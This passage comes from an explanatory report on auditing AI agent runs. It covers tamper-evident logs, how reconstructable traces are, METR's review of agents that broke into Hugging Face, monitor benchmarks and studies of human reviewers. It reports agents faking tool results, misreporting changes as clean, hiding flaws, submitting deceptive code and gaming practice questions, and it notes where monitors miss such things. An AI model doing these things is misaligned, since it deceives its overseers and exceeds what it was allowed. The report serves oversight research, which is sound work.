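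When Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found more undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as clean or absorbed into a new baseline. They did not count these, so the figure of 11 is too low. Transcripts of the main agent's sessions survived for only three of the seven projects, and three others had no transcript data at all, so an outsider has little besides the files the agent kept. Abdo and Brom call an agent's report of what it changed "a claim rather than evidence".

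An outside log also needs protection from later edits. Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only record prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Above that is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. At the top level, a digital signature lets a third party verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. Dechtiar and colleagues use a hash chain, and DDSE Foundation's signed hashes serve a similar purpose. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, however, had any protection of this kind. Even a signed chain can contain entries that were false when they were recorded, and it leaves out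 events that the recorder never captured.

### Measuring whether a record is enough

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, built a tool to measure whether a record contains enough to reconstruct a decision. The tool checks 12 fields, including the exact model version, the permissions, the raw messages and the retries and errors:

score = (fields present + ½ × fields partly present) / 12

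Public traces of a coding agent and a web-research agent each scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, scored 0.667, and an artificial example with especially thorough records scored 0.833.

The two public traces had the same score but different gaps. The coding trace contained nothing to identify who or what had evaluated the run, while the web-research trace lacked a full record of messages and tool calls. An average like this can hide a gap that makes a particular question unanswerable. Solozobov therefore also defines a stricter measure, which the released tool does not yet compute. For each property *p* that a claim depends on, such as the permission for an action,

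r_p = required pieces of evidence present / required pieces of evidence

and the claim's score is the lowest r_p among them, so a single property without any evidence brings it to zero.

Solozobov lists six preconditions for replaying a decision under changed conditions:

- the exact model version;
- the full input, including tool definitions and relevant memory;
- seeds or sampling settings, or known limits on the variation;
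- what the monitor saw;
- the permissions and rules in force;
- enough detail to recreate the environment and any side effects.

The tool checks only some of these requirements, and no trace met all of those it checks. None of the three real records specified the exact model version, which matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

Four records are too few to show how common such gaps are, and Solozobov alone chose the required fields and did not test them against other people's judgement. Two of the 12 fields do not come from the trace, which somewhat inflates the scores. Solozobov also ran no replays, so it is unknown whether records with higher scores replay better. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), an earlier pilot by Solozobov, compared six recording formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and also found that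 having a trace does not guarantee that someone can reconstruct the decision. In controlled experiments, however, Nian and colleagues could partly recover who or what was responsible for an action even when the usual logs were missing.

### What full recording costs

Recording adds little time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per recorded exchange, about 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

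The amount of storage needed depends on whether the bundle includes a snapshot of the environment. Shao and colleagues say raw traces are often several megabytes. At 5 megabytes each, traces from 1,000 runs a day would fill about 1.8 terabytes a year, which most firms can afford to store. If each run also came with a 2-gigabyte snapshot, the total would be about 730 terabytes a year. Saving only the differences between snapshots reduces this. A firm can also delete snapshots earlier than traces, but then it can't restart old runs.

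Personal data are harder to deal with. An agent that reads customers' emails leaves them in its trace, where everyone with access to the bundle can read them. DDSE Foundation recommends read-only access for auditors, which protects the record from changes but doesn't limit what they see. Removing personal details can make the record less useful, because if a firm deletes recipients' names, nobody can check whether the agent followed a rule about who may receive a message. Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder would let reviewers see that two messages went to the same person, but not whether that person was allowed to receive them.

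Passwords and access tokens can end up in a trace when an agent uses them in a command, and a saved state may contain working copies of them. Zheng and colleagues found that restoring a state can bring back a single-use approval the agent has already used. In their tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one. Firms can strip secrets from a bundle before storing it, but anyone restarting the agent then has to supply new credentials.

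## Reducing a long trace to what a person can read

A complete record helps only a reviewer who can get through it. Language models process text in units called tokens. If a token is about three quarters of an English word and a person reads 240 words a minute, then

reading time in minutes = tokens × 0.75 / 240 = tokens / 320

A trace of 14,347 tokens, a figure from a benchmark discussed later, takes about 45 minutes to read. Wang and colleagues mention runs of over 20 million tokens in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business. Reading one such run would take about 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

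These estimates are rough. People read code and error messages more slowly than prose, and a reviewer has to stop and think, but a reviewer of the renamed-account run could skip most of the 81 waiting turns in a few seconds. Token count is also a poor measure of how much a reviewer has to understand, since Wang and colleagues describe the decisions in Vending-Bench as simple.

Researchers face the same limit. Wang and colleagues left seven traces of more than 200,000 characters out of their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". A trace of 200,000 characters is about 50,000 tokens, at four characters per token, and would take a person a little over two and a half hours to read. A language model then annotated 96 of the remaining traces, about half, which was all the study's budget allowed. The findings about failed runs therefore leave out the longest ones, where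 audit reports are needed most.

### How reviewers studied the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked.

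The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 traces that included the agents' reasoning, each often many millions of tokens long. Working ten hours a day, they would have had 180 hours between them, enough to read about 3.5 million tokens, which might be a single trace. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would have taken another 260 hours at fifteen seconds each.

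A model therefore did most of the reading. The reviewers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by the end OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. A person would need over 20,000 hours to read 400 million tokens.

The reviewers chose twelve types of behaviour to search for, such as attempts to deceive people. For each type, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every trace section by section, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent running on the same model then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the traces, and wrote up its conclusions. The reviewers read many of the messages themselves, as well as passages from the traces chosen mostly by the analysis agents.

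Even the condensed material was too long. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, about 35 hours of reading for one person at 500 words a page. For three of the twelve searches, including one about agents evading security checks, the reviewers did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

Some of the analysis was also wrong, and the reviewers took a while to notice. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked some of the tool results in their own traces. The reviewers discovered this during follow-up work and added a search for it, which found clear evidence in 96 traces, or about 7%. Even that search missed several cases the reviewers knew about from elsewhere.

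Checking whether they had the right traces was easier. OpenAI had selected the first set, about 285 traces, by searching for signs of the break-in. To test it, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for each author's trace. The results suggested that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

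The check was possible because the message board separately recorded what the agents had done. A reviewer with only the agent's own trace has nothing to compare it with, which is another reason to keep a log outside the agent.

METR could not rule out that agents had faked results in ways too subtle for the searches to find. It also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the reviewers, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The traces had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from clues such as commands that print the date. These estimates were usually off by seconds, but one was off by about nine hours. METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but it says a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

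OpenAI published its own technical report in August 2026. Its review went back further, to the training of the models involved, and covered the reasoning, actions and outputs in "millions of model rollouts" (runs in training or testing). Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. OpenAI notes that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. A reviewer who reads a trace before anyone knows something went wrong does not have this advantage.

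After an earlier warning, according to OpenAI, staff found the relevant behaviour but did not treat it as a reason to act. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff said the run did not need to be stopped.

Readers of the two public reports depend on another round of selection. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, while METR's quotes some. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's interpretation of that reasoning largely on trust. They can check a little more of METR's, but OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

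### What each way of condensing loses

Filtering keeps some passages word for word and drops the rest. In their audit of benchmark scores, Shao and colleagues filter for events, files and lines that might be relevant to a score, and record the exact position of each. The filter errs toward keeping too much and does not label anything as cheating. A language model then judges these candidates one at a time and can open limited parts of the stored files for context. Finally, a program rejects any citation to something that does not exist.

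A reader of filtered passages sees what the agent actually did, but can't tell what the filter dropped. The first 285 traces in the Hugging Face review looked like a reasonable selection until METR compared them with the message board. Filtering can also separate facts that matter only together. In the earlier example, two agents each grant a customer a credit within their limits, so a judge that sees the credits one at a time may find nothing wrong.

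Summarising can put such facts side by side, because the writer can connect events from different parts of a run. But the reader gets the writer's interpretation instead of the original wording, and the overall impression can be too favourable even when every statement is accurate. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers had a second analysis agent check the first one's work, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

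Grouping by activity means sorting the steps of a run under headings such as "looking for the repository" or "setting up the server". The reader can skip whole groups, but events that happened close together may end up far apart, and sorting errors make the groups less reliable. METR had a model sort messages into 56 categories of work. The model could not reliably tell attempts to tamper with traces from attempts to trick the scoring software, so the reviewers merged the two categories.

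The shortest option is a list of decisions that the agent made on its own and that nobody has checked. It suits a busy reviewer because every item calls for a judgement. But an empty list may mean that there was nothing to check or that the monitor missed something. Some failures don't involve a clear decision. In the renamed-account run, such a list should include the rename, but it might well leave out the 81 turns and 20 minutes the agent wasted waiting, because the agent never decided to wait that long.

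A report can combine these methods, for example by opening with a list of decisions and linking each one to the original passages in the trace. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether this helps reviewers make better decisions.

### A test of whether monitors find the decisions that matter

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a software engineering benchmark for monitors that produce such lists. It has three test sets of 100 examples each. A monitor has to identify consequential decisions that a user should verify and locate the evidence for them.

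In SpecGAP, the monitor gets a software project and an incomplete description of what the software should do. Sun and colleagues started with complete descriptions and deleted 484 conditions, about five per example, without changing the code. One deleted condition was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models. The monitor should notice that the code implements a choice that the description doesn't specify. To build the answer key, Sun and colleagues matched each deleted condition to the code in two independent ways, once on its own and once together with the others. Human annotators then chose the correct match or rewrote the explanation.

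SilentSwap changes a project's code but leaves its description intact. Each project contains five altered behaviours, such as a scoring program that accepts answers with a similar meaning when the description requires an exact match. AI tools drafted the changes and the explanations, and human reviewers checked them. Every change had to fail a new test written to detect it but pass the project's existing tests, so a monitor that relies on the existing tests would miss it.

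FeedbackTrace uses real conversations in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done. Sun and colleagues cut each trace just before the objection and asked the monitor to identify the decision that prompted it. In one example, the agent's cleanup of a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. A model drafted the reference answers, and human reviewers checked them. Each answer names the decision, its effect, the choice the user should confirm and the smallest sufficient set of evidence.

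Two reviewers agreed on the final answer in 92% to 94% of cases in each set, so the answer keys seem fairly reliable. But only FeedbackTrace contains traces. SpecGAP and SilentSwap test whether a monitor can compare finished code with a description, which is only one part of understanding a run. FeedbackTrace relies on users' objections, so it misses decisions that users don't notice, and those may be the ones an audit report most needs to include.

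Sun and colleagues use nine measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Fixed rules determine three of the scores, and each of the other six is the average of two language models' scores.

| Test set | Measure | What it scores | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | semantic F1 | missing conditions identified | models |
| SpecGAP | question quality | questions to the user about those conditions | models |
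| SpecGAP | localization F1 | code cited as evidence | rule |
| SilentSwap | localization correctness | whether the monitor found the responsible code | models |
| SilentSwap | change correctness | whether it understood the change in behaviour | models |
| SilentSwap | localization score | overlap between cited and altered lines | rule |
| FeedbackTrace | verification point alignment | match with the decision in the answer key | models |
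| FeedbackTrace | evidence support score | whether the evidence is valid, direct and sufficient | models |
| FeedbackTrace | evidence hit rate | share of examples with at least one correct piece of evidence | rule |

F1 combines two things a reviewer cares about. Precision is the share of the monitor's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true items that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

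F1 alone doesn't show how much a monitor misses. A monitor that finds half of the missing conditions, and is right in half of its findings, has an F1 of 0.5. So does one that finds only a third of the conditions but is always right.

### How the behaviour graph works

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the material before a monitor reads it, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model, so the same input always produces the same graph. In their notation,

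*G* = *F*(*X*), *V* = *P*(*G*, *Q*), *Y* = *M*(*Q*, *V*)

where *X* is the trace or the code, *Q* the task requirements, *G* the graph, *V* the view that the monitor reads and *Y* its findings. *F* builds the graph, *P* presents it and *M* is the monitor.

The software first cuts the trace into pieces of evidence. Each piece has an identifier and keeps its original wording and position. Next, it combines pieces that belong to the same activity into a "behaviour", which consists of a demand, an action and a response. It then groups related behaviours by shared context or objective, and links groups where the evidence contains an explicit connection. The monitor receives the behaviours group by group, in their original order within each group, with the latest group marked as current and the others as history.

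In the renamed-account run, the demand might be the instruction to ask Alex Turner for the repository, the action might be the rename, and the response might be the directory listing with two Alex Turners. A monitor would see all three side by side instead of several steps apart. A reviewer could use the identifiers to go straight from the monitor's finding to the listing.

Code needs a different procedure. The software first ranks directories by how well they match the task description, and the monitor selects files from them. The software then looks for groups of behaviours in those files that directly match the description, and adds the groups linked to them. Each behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software presents all these groups with the matching passages of the description and the source code.

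This selection leaves out code that is more than one link away from anything in the description, although an agent may well have made an unrequested decision there. The graph also won't connect a decision to its later consequences unless something in the trace explicitly connects them.

### Results with and without the graph

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. The table shows six of the nine measures for three of those models. The first number in each cell is the model's score when it read the original material, and the second is its score with the graph.

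| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing conditions identified (semantic F1) | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.494 → 0.558 |
| SpecGAP: code cited as evidence (localization F1) | 0.501 → 0.569 | 0.368 → 0.409 | 0.497 → 0.603 |
| SilentSwap: change understood | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.690 → 0.730 |
| SilentSwap: altered lines located | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.555 → 0.681 |
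| FeedbackTrace: decision matched | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.480 → 0.600 | 0.550 → 0.610 |

The graph helps in most cases, often more with finding evidence than with interpreting it. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at locating the altered lines in SilentSwap, but no better at explaining what the alterations did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly better at locating evidence in SpecGAP with the graph, but slightly worse at identifying the missing conditions, as measured by F1. Better evidence is still useful in an audit report, because a reviewer who sees the right lines may understand them even if the monitor explains them incorrectly.

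Structuring the material does not always help. Sun and colleagues also tested an adapted version of RepoGraph, an existing tool that retrieves connected parts of a software project. Most monitors did worse with it than with the original material. Kimi K3's score for locating altered lines, for example, fell from 0.555 to 0.406.

Even the best monitors missed many of the decisions. The highest evidence hit rate was 0.61, so in 39 of 100 conversations the monitor cited none of the reference evidence for the decision the user later questioned. In some of these, the monitor may have cited other evidence that was just as good. The highest score for matching the decision was 0.518. If an audit report showed only about 60% of such decisions, a reader relying on it could not catch the rest.

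The scores from language models may be biased, because one of the two judges, GLM-5.2, belongs to the same family as GLM-5.3, a monitor that did well on several measures. Averaging its scores with those of a judge from another family reduces any favouritism but does not remove it. The hit rate does not have this problem, because a fixed rule determines it.

The monitors did worse on longer traces. Sun and colleagues divided the examples into thirds by length and averaged the scores of three monitors. Without the graph, the evidence hit rate fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of FeedbackTrace to 0.422 in the longest. The graph raised the rate in the longest third to 0.53, recovering less than half of the loss. FeedbackTrace traces average about 54,000 tokens, which would take a person nearly three hours to read. Many of the Hugging Face traces contain millions of tokens, so monitors that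 read them directly would probably miss more.

### Who should write the summary

The agent that did the work can summarize it with the least extra computation, since it already has the whole run in its context. But it may leave out what matters most, as the agent that renamed its own account did. When Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks adapted from real problems, it did not disclose the key flaw in any of them. In one task, some of the data reserved for checking a model had slipped into its training data, so the model's score appeared to improve. In another, the new method and the one it was compared with had different search budgets.

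Sun and colleagues then added software that made Codex stop for reviews at certain points, gave it criteria for each review and let it retrieve evidence through the graph. With this software, Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks. An agent can report on its own work more fully if it has to check specific questions against the record. Five selected cases do not show how often this works, or how many needless questions the reviews would raise in ordinary use.

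A second option is to use the same model in a fresh context, where it has not just spent hours pursuing the goal. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a manager assigns subtasks, an executor carries them out and an auditor checks the results. All three normally run on the same model. The executor writes a report, which the system treats as unverified. The auditor may use the report to find the relevant files or windows, but must inspect them itself without changing anything. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it.

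With this arrangement, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 80.7% of the 114 computer tasks in WeaveBench, up from 51.8% without it. The gain suggests the audits are good enough to keep an agent on track, but it doesn't show how often they are correct, since planning in small steps and starting each step with a fresh context may also have helped.

The auditor never sees the executor's trace, and the system discards that trace after each round. Not seeing the trace keeps the executor's reasoning from influencing the auditor, which is an advantage because GPT-5.6 Sol readily adopted the perspective of the agents it read about. But the auditor can only describe the state it finds. If an executor copied a customer list to an outside address and then deleted its local copy, an inspection of the files might show nothing unusual. A firm would have to keep the traces for its reviewers to investigate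 such cases.

The remaining option is an independent monitor, a different model that reads the trace from outside and should be less likely to share the agent's blind spots or cover for it. How much independence helps is unclear. METR's analysis agents used OpenAI's own models, so its experience doesn't show whether another company's model would have given a less charitable account. The AgentMonBench results suggest that the monitor's ability also matters a great deal. With the graph, evidence hit rates ranged from 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and a monitor that misses most of the evidence offers little protection even if it is independent.

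A reviewer can test a summary, whoever wrote it, by drawing steps at random from the trace and checking whether the summary accounts for them. If a reviewer checks 60 random steps from a long trace and finds none missing, they can be 95% confident that the summary omits fewer than 5% of the steps. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how complete a summary is, but it can easily miss a single serious omission. A random sample of 20 of the 98 actions in the renamed-account run would include the rename only about one time in five. A reviewer who looked at every action that changed something outside the agent would see the rename, provided that the recording software marks those actions.

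## Checking a finished run from its report

Even when a report shows a fault, the reader has to recognise it as one. In 2026 several research groups measured how often people recognise such faults. Their participants read traces, summaries or finished code rather than complete audit reports, but most had to judge, as a reviewer would, whether the agent's work was right.

### What people missed in an ordinary trace

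Magentic-UI is a Microsoft program in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users see the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a short summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check this agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

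In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the pizza task went wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

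In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. A reviewer who saw only a plausible dollar total could not detect the estimate or the assumption about residence.

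The faulty pizza order had a different cause. The trace recorded three items in the basket, and the participant read and believed this, but the browser showed only two. A report based on the text of the trace would have repeated the mistake, while a screenshot of the basket would have revealed it.

Some participants knowingly accepted flaws. One got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The recipe decision seems reasonable, since the participant knew what was missing and did not need it. The website decision is harder to defend, because the participant had found a reason to check but did not do so. An experimenter comparing only the final answer with an answer key would count both as misses.

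Participants also found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a run after doing something else. They wanted to do other things during runs because the agents are slow.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
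- The *citation* summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below that, it listed assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests.

Twelve participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option. They always had access to the full trace.

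| Design | Faulty answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification seems to have a clear lead, but each design had its own three questions, so the specification's faulty answers may have been easier to spot. One was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park offered classes before 7 a.m., which sounds doubtful even before anyone opens the trace. One of the flowchart's faulty answers was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which few people would find suspicious at first sight.

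The scoring also varied by design, with "Insufficient information" counting as correct for both of the citation design's faulty answers but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. And 23 answers is a small sample. Even if they were all independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification.

Participants took longest with the specification, and went back to the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. Several found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done and had to consult the trace to make sense of it. That is annoying for the reader, but the extra reading may well have helped them catch errors, and may explain some of the specification's advantage.

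On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. Eight of them also ranked the four displays by how well each would help them check the agent's work, and the full trace came first overall. A firm that chose a report by asking its reviewers which they preferred could easily pick one they didn't consider the best for checking the agent's work.

### The same catch rate with more confidence

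Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the specification and tested it on 12 new people. The interface now showed the list of requirements and assumptions next to the trace, and clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant its status remained unknown.

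Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

Overall accuracy was 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary trace and 77% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The paper does not report the catch rate separately, but it gives average times and confidence ratings for each combination of right and wrong answers, and only one set of counts fits these averages.

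| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a faulty answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rejecting a faulty answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a faulty answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 54% of the faulty answers with both interfaces, and accuracy was higher with the new one only because they raised two fewer false alarms. They rejected faulty answers about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. Their confidence also rose, and it rose most when they were wrong. With the new interface, they felt surer about the faulty answers they accepted than about the ones they caught.

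Hedges' *g*, the measure used in the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 0.18 on accuracy, −0.65 on the time taken to reject a faulty answer, and 0.85 on confidence when accepting a faulty answer.

An effect size measures the difference in the sample, but a confidence interval is needed to show how much of it could be due to chance. For accuracy, the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could moderately reduce accuracy or greatly improve it. The interval for time saved also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The interval for misplaced confidence just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), but the calculation treats the 22 answers as if they came from 22 unrelated people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

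The identical catch rates are disappointing, but they don't prove that the new interface doesn't work, because the study was small. Even if the interface really raised the catch rate from 54% to 70%, which would be a valuable improvement, about one in six studies with 24 faulty answers per interface would find no improvement by chance.

The report was also partly wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the annotations on the agent's own account, so if the agent claimed to have met a requirement, the interface marked it as met, even if the claim was false. Participants who accepted a faulty answer may have read carefully but been misled by an incorrect tick. The study therefore measures how well people do with a summary that repeats the agent's mistakes, not with one from a monitor that has checked the agent's claims.

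### Defects that pass the automatic checks

In the controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, automatic checks gave a similar false assurance. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in Python, with an agent writing the code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in the work only after it passed the automatic checks, and they were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

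The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. In the last two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They recognised four more but failed to repair them, so they noticed 45% in total. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible defects, but give no comparable rate. A visible defect would have been difficult to miss, because participants could not finish a task while its checks were failing.

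The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began as the other ended. Average confidence was similar for both, at 4.50 and 4.08 out of 5.

Participants' confidence was generally a poor guide to whether a defect remained. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect was still present. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, but their confidence showed no sign of becoming more accurate. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. These averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes against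 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on the repair.

The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 43 failures:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
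| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

The billing program shows how these checks differ. It ignored refunds, and rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that. Testing a cancelled charge would take more thought but wouldn't reveal it either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. To think of that test, a participant had to ask how this particular program might fail.

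In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never looked for a specific problem. A risk attribution report is supposed to tell reviewers where to look, so it might have helped them. When participants produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. This is the study's most encouraging figure for audit reports because it suggests that people usually understand good evidence once they have it. But most of these participants had designed the test themselves and knew what result to expect. Someone who finds the same evidence in a report might be more likely to overlook it.

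People also got better with practice. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second half, but more of those checks addressed a relevant risk, and people interpreted the results better.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the evidence is weak. The pattern fits the older research on automation, in which people monitored a system less closely when it usually worked.

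Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

A firm can't easily tell from computer activity whether someone is reviewing properly. Typing rate and the amount of mouse movement did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, against 43% when they missed it. They may have spent the extra time reading or thinking.

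### Finding information is not the same as judging a run

A better display can help people find things in a trace without helping them decide whether the work is acceptable. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) tested an interface that sorts a trace into a feed of actions, a timeline, a list of files and a console. Eight participants answered questions about two agent runs, one in the new interface and one in the dashboard that came with the agent. In these runs, which lasted 19 to 40 minutes, the agent was either training a program to classify medical images or improving a prompt for answering medical questions.

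With the new interface, participants took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One person scored only 50% with the old dashboard, and without that score its average would have been about 84%.

To test whether chance could explain the gap in speed, Zhao and colleagues considered every way of swapping the two interface labels within each participant's results. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and only six produce a gap at least as large as the real one, which gives the reported *p* = 0.023. The interface probably makes looking things up faster, at least for people like these eight.

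Participants answered questions on topics such as what the agent did, how it spent its time and which files it produced, with directions on where in the interface to look. A reviewer has no such quiz and must work out which questions are worth asking. In one run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A participant could correctly report how long this run took and which files the agent wrote, and still think the prompt was good. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants whether they would accept the work.

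Faster lookup is still useful, because saving 55 seconds on each of 15 questions gives reviewers nearly 14 minutes per run that they could spend on checking. Zhao and colleagues' program also has an automated manager that judges the agent's work against a list of criteria and writes an audit report, but they tested this report by sending it back to the agent, not by giving it to people.

A more recent study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did ask people to judge the work, with better results. It turned finished traces into an interactive graph, with the agent's operations as boxes and the connections between them as lines. In an experiment with 20 regular users of agents, people understood the run better and detected more errors with the graph than in a "prompt-only" condition. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the graph seems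 to work best as a starting point for examining the other evidence.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor result for the flowchart, which also showed a run as boxes and lines. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with having no graph, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with two other summaries, on different questions. A diagram can be better than no diagram but worse than a list of assumptions. Wu and colleagues' participants could also edit their graph, which may have made them examine it more closely.

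### What developers do at work

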